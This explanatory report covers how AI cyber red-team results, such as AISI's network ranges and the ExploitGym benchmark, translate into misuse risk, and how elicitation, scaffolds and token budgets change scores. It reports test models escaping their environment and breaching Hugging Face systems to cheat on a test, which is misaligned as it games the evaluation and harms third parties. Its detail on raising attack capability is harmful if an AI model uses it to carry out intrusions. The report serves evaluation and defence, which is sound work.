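# How model capability in red-team demonstrations bears on inferring real-world AI misuse risk

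## What a red-team demonstration shows, and where the model's capability enters

A red-team demonstration is a controlled test in which people or programs play the adversary and try to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system carry out an attack, help with one or fall victim to one. Red-teaming began in the armed forces and spread to computer security and then to AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that along the way it narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. Major developers now publish safety evaluations before they release a model, and according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. Many of these tests concern misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm.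 Because a demonstration is a test and not actual misuse, inferring real-world risk from it takes several steps.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, directed it to attack a simulated company network in a sequence of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. A bank would want to know whether the attack would work on its own network, which is defended. A regulator would want to know whether attacks will become more common or more costly, and Anthropic has to decide who may use the model and with what protections. AISI drew a narrower conclusion, that the model can at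 least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has got it inside the network.

### Capability and related terms

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. Capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation: the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model attempts an attack of many steps. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed the range in only 3 of 10 attempts, so a high score on isolated skills does not translate directly into success at a long attack.

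Both figures measure capability, meaning what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, rather than its inclination to do it. AISI explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access, so the result doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone unasked. Similarly, a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, another developer, broke out of their test environment and compromised systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno interprets the incident as dangerous capability converging with misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. The incident was not misuse, since nobody told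 the models to attack Hugging Face, but it is evidence of what a person could direct such models to do.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's capability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computation. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold built by Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The 5 percent score reflected one particular set-up and was a poor guide to the model's capability.

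Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping an attacker, such as training it to refuse, screening requests and answers with classifiers, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply despite them. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that developers consider testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. Testing without safeguards measures what the model could do for an attacker, while testing with them measures how hard the attacker must work to get that help. The difference between the two results matters much less for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the user can remove the safeguards.

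The last term, uplift, is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the tools they already had, though usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper, which counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, with AISI, which ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human. It therefore helps to check what a developer's report is comparing when it uses the word.

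### Tool, target or defence

More capability does not always mean more risk. The direction depends on the part the model plays in the demonstration.

In AISI's network test, the model was the attacker's tool, so greater capability raises the risk, other things being equal. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 and never reached the end.

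In other demonstrations the model is the target. *GreyZone* (2026) studies attacks on applications built from AI agents (models that act through tools). In one episode, an agent named Morty rejected a request from an automated red-teaming service. The service then claimed to have authorisation, and Morty accepted the claim and followed an instruction to contact a second agent. Confidential values from a memo crossed the boundary that should have contained them. A more capable model might have seen through the claim, which would lower the risk. But its owner might also trust it with more tools and wider access, so one successful deception could do more harm. Which effect is larger depends on the attacker's ability as well as the target's, so the target's benchmark scores are not enough to determine it.

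When a model is part of the defence, greater capability lowers the risk. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reported that it used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. CSIS also cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. So a demonstration in which an attack evades a weak AI monitor will overstate the danger to an organisation with a strong one.

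One release can put a model in all three positions at once. AISI describes cyber capability as dual-use for this reason. A test that puts the model in only one position cannot measure the release's net effect.

### Four claims in one headline

"AI takes over company network" can mean four different things: that the model did it once, that it can do it reliably, that it makes real attackers more successful, or that harm will rise. People move from one claim to the next without noticing, although each later claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

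An existence proof shows that something happened once, and it requires a verified success under stated conditions. Verification takes care because an agent can cooperate along the way without the attack succeeding. In another *GreyZone* episode, a red-teaming service used the application's feedback to refine its request, and the exchange moved forward, but the target credential never appeared in any reply. A verified success sets a lower bound on capability. As Barnett and Thiergart put it, the system can certainly do at least this much.

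Kaur quantifies the strength of such evidence by comparing two hypotheses, that the model can produce the harmful result under some method of elicitation and that it cannot under any. If the test would wrongly register a success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds in favour of "can" by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1 percent. A run of failures barely changes the odds when the behaviour is rare, because a capable model would also fail to show it most of the time.

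Reliability needs a rate, and a rate needs enough independent attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, by the exact 95 percent interval that statisticians use for small counts. The count itself can mislead. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the answer to the last, has in Kaur's accounting run one trial and not a hundred. A rate also belongs to more than the model. Kaur lists the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the statement of who attacks, with what resources, by which steps and to what end) and the sampling protocol, and a change in any of them alters the number while the model stays as it was. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) offers a measurement of this: the kind of risk named in the red team's instructions shifted what the team elicited about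 as much as the choice of target model did. Even the model may not hold still. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a newer saved version under the same name, took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

A model that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who can retry. At a 30 percent success rate, five independent attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Retrying gives the attacker this advantage only when failures have no consequences, as on AISI's range, where the model was not penalised for setting off alerts.

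Showing that a model makes real attackers more successful requires comparing how people perform with and without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They propose testing people alone with their usual tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Uplift is then the ratio U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone). If 2 novices in 50 complete a task unaided and 10 in 50 complete it with the model, U is 5. If people complete it only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. AISI's ten attempts are impressive, but they belong to the AI-alone condition, which is not part of the calculation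 of U.

The ratio also depends on whose performance is measured. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that automated tests, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants each assume a different kind of attacker. With Mythos Preview, a professional intruder might save some hours, while a novice might become able to carry out an attack that was previously beyond them. A single figure for "attackers" would hide that difference. A reliability figure can't replace the ratio, because an unreliable model can still give large uplift if attempts take little time and money, and a reliable one may give little to people who could already do the job.

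A rise in harm requires still more, because risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. NIST notes that harm often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, that a model makes only some of them easier, and that the rest may require infrastructure, distribution or materials. Attackers may already have better tools than a model. The number of people who try matters as much as how well each does. A small uplift for many new attackers could add more harm than a large uplift for a few, and defenders with the same model might cancel out either.

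### The chain of inference

Between the test and the harm lie seven links. In the network case they look like this.

1. **The tested system:** which version of Mythos Preview produced the result, with what scaffold, how much computation and which safeguards.
2. **Other models:** whether weaker models could do the same, what a stronger one would do where this one failed, and whether it would attack in a different way altogether.
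3. **The human attacker:** what a particular sort of person or group gains from the model over the tools they have now.
4. **The real target:** how far the result survives on a network with active defenders and alarms, or one the attacker has not yet entered.
5. **The deployed service:** who can reach the model, what its safeguards block, and how many people try.
6. **Later models:** when better models will arrive, and when comparable ones will become cheap or open-weight.
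7. **Harm:** how many additional successful attacks follow, and what each one costs.

Capability enters at the first link and changes the answer at every later one, but a demonstration can either overstate or understate it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may also perform much better in real settings than in a narrow test. Both can be true of the same model. AISI's range was easier than a defended network, but AISI also expected that the model would have gone further with more computation.

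How many links in the chain someone needs to establish depends on the decision they face. The bank can act on the lower bound alone. AISI advises organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, which makes sense even if Mythos Preview turns out to help real attackers very little. Anthropic needs to establish more, because NIST asks developers to assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place for each planned deployment. A regulator who wants to claim that losses will grow needs evidence for all seven links, and ten runs on one simulated network provide evidence mainly about the first.

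## Establishing which model was tested and how hard it was pushed

News of a demonstration usually gives only a model's name and a result. Readers need more than that to draw a conclusion, because developers keep changing a model without changing its name, and a single version can score very differently depending on what the testers gave it. The table lists seven facts about the test that readers need first, the effect each can have, and the answers for AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network.

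| Fact to record | How it can change the result | The Last Ones, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The developer may train the model further without renaming it | The earlier of two Mythos Preview checkpoints |
| Safeguards | A refusal counts as a failure even if the model has the skill | AISI does not say |
| Tools and scaffold | A missing tool or a full memory can end a run early | A simple agent; AISI gave details only later |
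| Token budget | The model may run out before it finishes | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Runs and scoring | Counting the best of many attempts raises the score | 10 attempts, all counted |
| Starting access | A start inside the network skips the break-in | Inside the network |
| Human help | A person can correct a wrong turn | An instruction to attack, then none |

### Working through The Last Ones

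AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which were successful. If those three completed all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three successful runs.

AISI does not say in its April post whether the model's safeguards were on. This doesn't affect the finding that the model can carry out the attack, but it does affect what the test shows about the deployed service. A customer might have got the same help if the safeguards were on, but if they were off, the test gives no information about that. In December 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a harder range, for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested both with their cyber safeguards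 disabled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra tested was also a pre-release version, so the model customers received some days later differed in its safeguards and possibly in other ways.

More detail about the scaffold for The Last Ones was published two months after the April post. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and says that AISI ran its cyber tests under a near-identical protocol. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to read at once, the model replaces the older part with its own summary, a step called compaction. The models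 in that study could read only a few hundred thousand tokens at a time, so a run of 100 million tokens would be impossible without compaction. The software also told the model whether it had completed the whole task, but gave no hints about partial progress. Such feedback can raise scores substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting models submit further answers added 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. The effect is probably smaller on a network, since an intruder can usually see whether they have gained control.

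The number of runs affects both the precision of each score and comparisons between models. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten runs each at the full 100 million tokens. Several older models got five runs at that budget, and two of the oldest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, stopped at 10 million. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 can therefore be compared on equal terms, but any gap between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 3.7 could reflect the tenfold larger budget as well as the better model.

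Scoring rules also differ between organisations. AISI averages over all attempts, whereas OpenAI counts one of its own cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, according to the appendix of *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of single attempts would pass 81 percent of the time under OpenAI's rule. Excluding runs can also affect the reported success rate. News reports said that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in "every completed run". Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for the newer model and 11 of 11 for the older one, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. Excluding that run changes little, but in a test with three successes in ten, excluding one failure would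 move the rate noticeably.

In The Last Ones, the model began with access to the network, so the test provides no evidence about whether it could break in. Testers can also be wrong about the starting point, as AISI was in Zero Energy. AISI meant the models to begin outside the protected part of the network, but a router configuration error let them reach internal servers without first compromising the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They still had no login credentials. The models did succeed, but their success supports a narrower claim than AISI designed the test to support. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

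Nobody steered Mythos Preview during its runs, so the result measures what the model does alone, but many attackers would watch the model work and correct it. AISI said in its discussion of Zero Energy that human steering, better scaffolds and larger budgets could each improve on the performance it measured.

### How the token budget changes the result

Of the seven facts, the token budget is the one whose effect AISI has measured most thoroughly. Evaluators used to cap it at a few million tokens or less because older models got stuck early and wasted the rest. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million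 tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million.

The Last Ones is a more extreme case. AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped the April test at 10 million, Mythos Preview would have scored 0 out of 10 on this range, and readers would have wrongly concluded that AI could not yet take over a company network.

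Long tasks suffer most from a cap because they need the most text. AISI compared the tokens that agents needed with the time that skilled humans needed for the same task, on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The relationship followed a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

In practice, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first, including the attacks that matter most for misuse. AISI measures capability on its short cyber tasks by time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that a model completes with 80 percent reliability. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased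 that horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

AISI uses the low cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over the years. The cap keeps results comparable between models, and without it the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. This is sensible for measuring a trend, but it is a mistake to read the capped score as the most that a model can do.

To tell whether a budget was large enough, one can plot the score against the budget and look at the right-hand end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of the slope there. With y(B) as the score in percentage points at the largest tested budget B,

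g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They speak of a plateau when g is below 1. Suppose that a model completes 60 percent of the steps on average at 50 million tokens and 63 percent at 100 million. Then g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10, and the curve is still rising steeply. In the April test Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its 3 in 10 and its average of 22 steps are lower bounds. A plateau is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, however, because it may reflect the scaffold. A model that keeps losing track of its earlier work will gain nothing from more tokens until someone improves its memory.

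Runs with large token budgets can be inexpensive. In AISI's work with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes recording the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 3 attempts in 10 succeed, an attacker pays for about 3.3 attempts per success. This measure also helps in choosing a token budget. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Although the two models had nearly identical success counts, an attacker paying for each run would notice the difference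 in cost.

### One name, two versions

In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in none.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint failed it in April after getting stuck on the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial equipment. AISI had warned against inferring from this that the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because the test never measured that skill. For any failure on a long task, it helps to record where the model stopped, since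 the later steps remain untested.

The two checkpoints also respond differently to a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one levelled off within 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, completing most but not all of the 32 steps on average, while the earlier one was still improving at that point. Their curve is based on five runs, and in its May post AISI still expected recent models to gain from budgets above 100 million. If the plateau is real, more tokens would do little for the newer checkpoint under the same scaffold, and further gains would have to come from better tools or human help.

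Confusion between the versions contributed to a public argument. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in cyber capability and restricted its release, and sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. To examine the dispute, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index in June 2026 and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). But some of the published comparisons had used an earlier internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. In Epoch's view, sceptics who relied on those comparisons weren't necessarily wrong about that checkpoint.

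Epoch's "April" version is the newer checkpoint, whose success on Cooling Tower AISI reported in May. AISI's April post describes the earlier checkpoint. Matching the sources by month would therefore pair Epoch's 7-month lead, which belongs to the newer checkpoint, with the earlier checkpoint's 3 in 10 on The Last Ones. AISI's results fit Epoch's explanation when they are matched by checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer checkpoint finished it in 6. With ten runs per model, the difference could be due to chance, but the Cooling Tower result also fits Epoch's explanation.

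Epoch's second reason for the dispute is that many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum. Two models of different ability then get similar scores, just as two mathematicians would on a school arithmetic test. Saturation can set in well below 100 percent if some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, contains 898 real software vulnerabilities, and the model must use each one to run code of its own, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent allow this. Epoch therefore treats 65 percent as full marks, so a raw score of 50 percent becomes 77 percent. Newer benchmarks of this kind, on which the leading models still had room to improve, showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's own set of short tasks has the same problem at the top. Even with the 2.5-million-token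 cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

How hard people push a model can also distort evidence from outside the laboratory. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their own software, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Epoch points out that the programme came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a leap in ability is much better for exploiting known flaws, where benchmarks hold the task fixed, than for finding new ones.

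### Under-elicitation

Testers under-elicit a model when their set-up gets less out of it than the model can do. The best-known case in cyber security is GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on CyberSecEval 2. Meta, which published the benchmark in 2024, concluded from such scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, redid the tests and obtained far higher scores. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, and others have since cited their results.

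Glazunov and Brand's account shows how much the original set-up had held the models back. Meta gave the model a program's full source code and asked for a single answer in a fixed format. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or try again. Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run calculations and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an attempt had worked, and the researchers let the model make several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

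Glazunov and Brand varied the number of attempts separately from the tools and room to reason, so their effects can be compared. The scores are averages with partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's procedure, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02, close to the 0.05 in Meta's paper. Twenty attempts under that procedure raised the score only to 0.20, and all of the answers behind the gain earned only partial credit. The tools and room to reason account for most of the rise, since they took the model to 0.71 in a single attempt, and ten attempts with them raised the score to 1.

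The same scaffold hardly helped a weaker model. With twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 under Meta's procedure and 0.21 with Naptime, partly because smaller models had trouble using several tools in sequence and partly because the prompt never said that the model had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence that said so raised the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to 0.72. A scaffold that does little for today's model may therefore help the next one a great deal, and testers can't assume that elicitation tuned for an old model will suit a new one.

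A repeat of a test can also overstate the gain from better elicitation. On a second group of CyberSecEval 2 tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the test programs could be crashed in an unintended, much easier way. When they removed this flaw, the score fell to 0.55. They had also installed a more sensitive crash detector, which by itself raised the model's score for a single attempt under the original prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. Better elicitation therefore explains part of the original gain, and the rest came from the easier crashes and the more sensitive detector.

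Glazunov and Brand wrote that such tools needed much more progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work, and they did not think their results showed that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman also distinguishes whether a model is dangerous from whether it was tested well. Stein-Perlman agrees with Meta that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but argues that Meta's tests gave no good reason to believe this. Meta's conclusion was correct by luck, since the same tests would have given the same reassurance about a stronger model.

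Stein-Perlman gives further examples from his 2025 review of the large developers' evaluation reports. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability and later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these cases because they were bad. More broadly, he complains that outsiders mostly can't check the results because developers disclose too little about how they elicited them.

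To make its elicitation more systematic, AISI has its research teams share a checklist, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The teams set a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from those they use for measurement, because a prompt tuned on the test tasks may fit only those tasks. They look for gross failures, such as an agent that uses its tools incorrectly, and try the known prompting techniques before they conclude that a model cannot do something. The techniques range from prompts that break a task into parts to groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. The teams also record negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

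AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. A developer whose model falls just short of a danger threshold after light prompting has thus shown very little. But a checklist can't guarantee that testers have found everything. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often fail to transfer from one model or task to another.

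### When the testers' best effort bounds what attackers can do

Weak elicitation invalidates a claim that attackers could not make a model do more, though it doesn't undermine a claim that the model can do something. Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sets out what the first claim requires. The method it describes, human-bounding elicitation, aims to put an upper limit on the dangerous performance that a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. The developer can't run the test with real attackers, so a red team takes their place, and the result bounds misuse only if the team is at least as capable as those attackers.

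Checking this condition means comparing the red team's labour and skill with those of the attackers it represents. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors represents terrorists acting alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists who might try to use the model, and each member is likely to be more skilled. If the team fails to get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists will probably fail too. The same result would be weak evidence that an intelligence service would fail, because an intelligence service can hire more and better people.

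The comparison between a red team and an attacker should also include computing power. A skilled team that stops each run at 2.5 million tokens does not represent an attacker with $100 to spend, because $100 bought about ten runs of up to 50 million tokens each at the prices AISI reported. AISI's protocol also distinguishes attackers by technical ability, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. A report that claims an upper bound should therefore specify which attacker the bound covers and show that the red team exceeded that attacker in all three.

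By this standard, AISI's tests on The Last Ones don't set an upper limit on what anyone could do with the models. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple, general techniques to establish the minimum a model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also described the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities, not upper limits. Mythos Preview's failure in 7 of 10 attempts is therefore not evidence that a determined attacker with a better scaffold would fail as often.

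Human-bounding elicitation is harder to achieve for the public than for any single attacker, because thousands of people build and publish scaffolds and a red team has to compete with the best of them. Clymer concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a team that represents the entire research community. He replies that lone attackers copy most of these methods from publications, which the red team can also read. If the team keeps up with new publications and repeats its tests as methods improve, it stays ahead of the lone attacker even though it is far behind the public as a whole.

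This reply works for attackers who depend on public tools, provided that the red team repeats its tests. Between rounds, the bound can stop holding without anyone noticing. Meta published CyberSecEval 2 in 2024, and by June of that year Project Zero had overturned its results with a model whose parameters had not changed. If a developer tests only once, before release, the bound covers only the scaffolds available that month.

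The reply is weaker against a capable group that keeps its methods to itself, since the red team can't copy what it never sees. The developer would then have to show that its own team could have found comparable methods, which again depends on labour and skill, but against a much stronger opponent. It could also leave a margin for future improvements, as Clymer suggests in recommending forecasting as well as monitoring. But nobody has a reliable way to set that margin. In the work with Irregular, AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain from larger budgets came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

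Repeating the tests also protects people only if the developer can act on the results. Clymer explicitly requires that the model stay on the developer's secure servers, so that the developer can restrict access or strengthen the safeguards if a new scaffold makes a harmless model dangerous. With an open-weight model, a later test can still show that the bound has failed, but the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need a bound that holds for every scaffold anyone will build during the model's useful life, and a red team can't establish that with only the methods available when it runs its tests.

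## Deciding what a success or a failure says about weaker and stronger models

Readers of a demonstration often care about a model other than the one tested. Attackers may have only a free model, and the developer may have released a better one since the test. Readers can infer different things about these models depending on whether the tested model succeeded and whether the other model is weaker or stronger. In the table, "weak" and "strong" describe the tested model's rank among the models that could attempt the same task.

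| Result | The tested model | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model succeeds | It can do the task under the test's conditions | Little; those just below it deserve their own test | Most probably have the skill too |
| A weak model fails | It did not do the task with this set-up | They would probably fail with the same set-up | Nothing |
| A strong model succeeds | It can do the task under the test's conditions | Nothing | The few above it probably have the skill too |
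| A strong model fails | It did not do the task with this set-up | They would probably fail too, if it failed for lack of skill | Little; the next release may succeed |

We can infer the most about other models from a weak model's success or a strong model's failure. Suppose that ten models differ only in their skill at some task. If the second weakest succeeds, the eight stronger models should be able to succeed too, and if the second strongest fails for lack of skill, the eight weaker models should also fail. A success by the strongest model doesn't show whether any of the other nine could succeed. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, its success didn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the same, and only AISI's separate runs showed that Opus 4.6 fell short.

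### "If a weak model can do it, a stronger one can"

This argument sounds obvious, but for misuse the conclusion has to be that an attacker could get the attack out of the stronger model. That takes four premises:

1. The stronger model has the skills that the weaker one used.
2. It uses them when an attacker asks.
3. The attacker has access to it.
4. The target is still as easy to attack as it was in the test.

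The evidence for the first premise is good when the models are far apart in capability. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave seven models one attempt at each of the benchmark's 898 vulnerabilities, with a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, while the other five models each exploited between 4 and 54. Those five exploited 61 different vulnerabilities between them, and the top two together exploited 57 of those. The published overlaps imply that Mythos Preview exploited 54 of the 61 and GPT-5.5 exploited 47. Some of their misses were probably bad luck, since each model had only one attempt per vulnerability.

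The premise is less reliable when the models are close in ability. Mythos Preview failed on 29 of the 120 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 exploited. GPT-5.5 had a lower total but led by 22 to 12 on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system and the hardest of the benchmark's three areas. A model with a better overall score can still be worse at the skill an attack needs, so the comparison should use scores from the relevant area.

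A stronger model may also have the skill but not use it. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited only 7 vulnerabilities, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the records of its runs and found that it often stopped early after judging the flaw unexploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Models trained to refuse can also keep refusing after a developer turns off its content filters. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused 23. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88 percent of them before the model had used any tools.

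Some of these obstacles would stop an attacker more effectively than others. A better prompt might keep a model from giving up, much as Glazunov and Brand got much better results from Gemini 1.5 Flash by adding one sentence. The filter test used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filters work against someone who disguises the request. Even if the stronger model never helps, the attacker still has the weaker model that succeeded.

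The premise about access fails when a developer restricts the stronger model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners.

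Restrictions like these delay access to a capability by months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, made the same comparison in its own tests. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, so an attacker who wants that help doesn't have to remove the safeguards.

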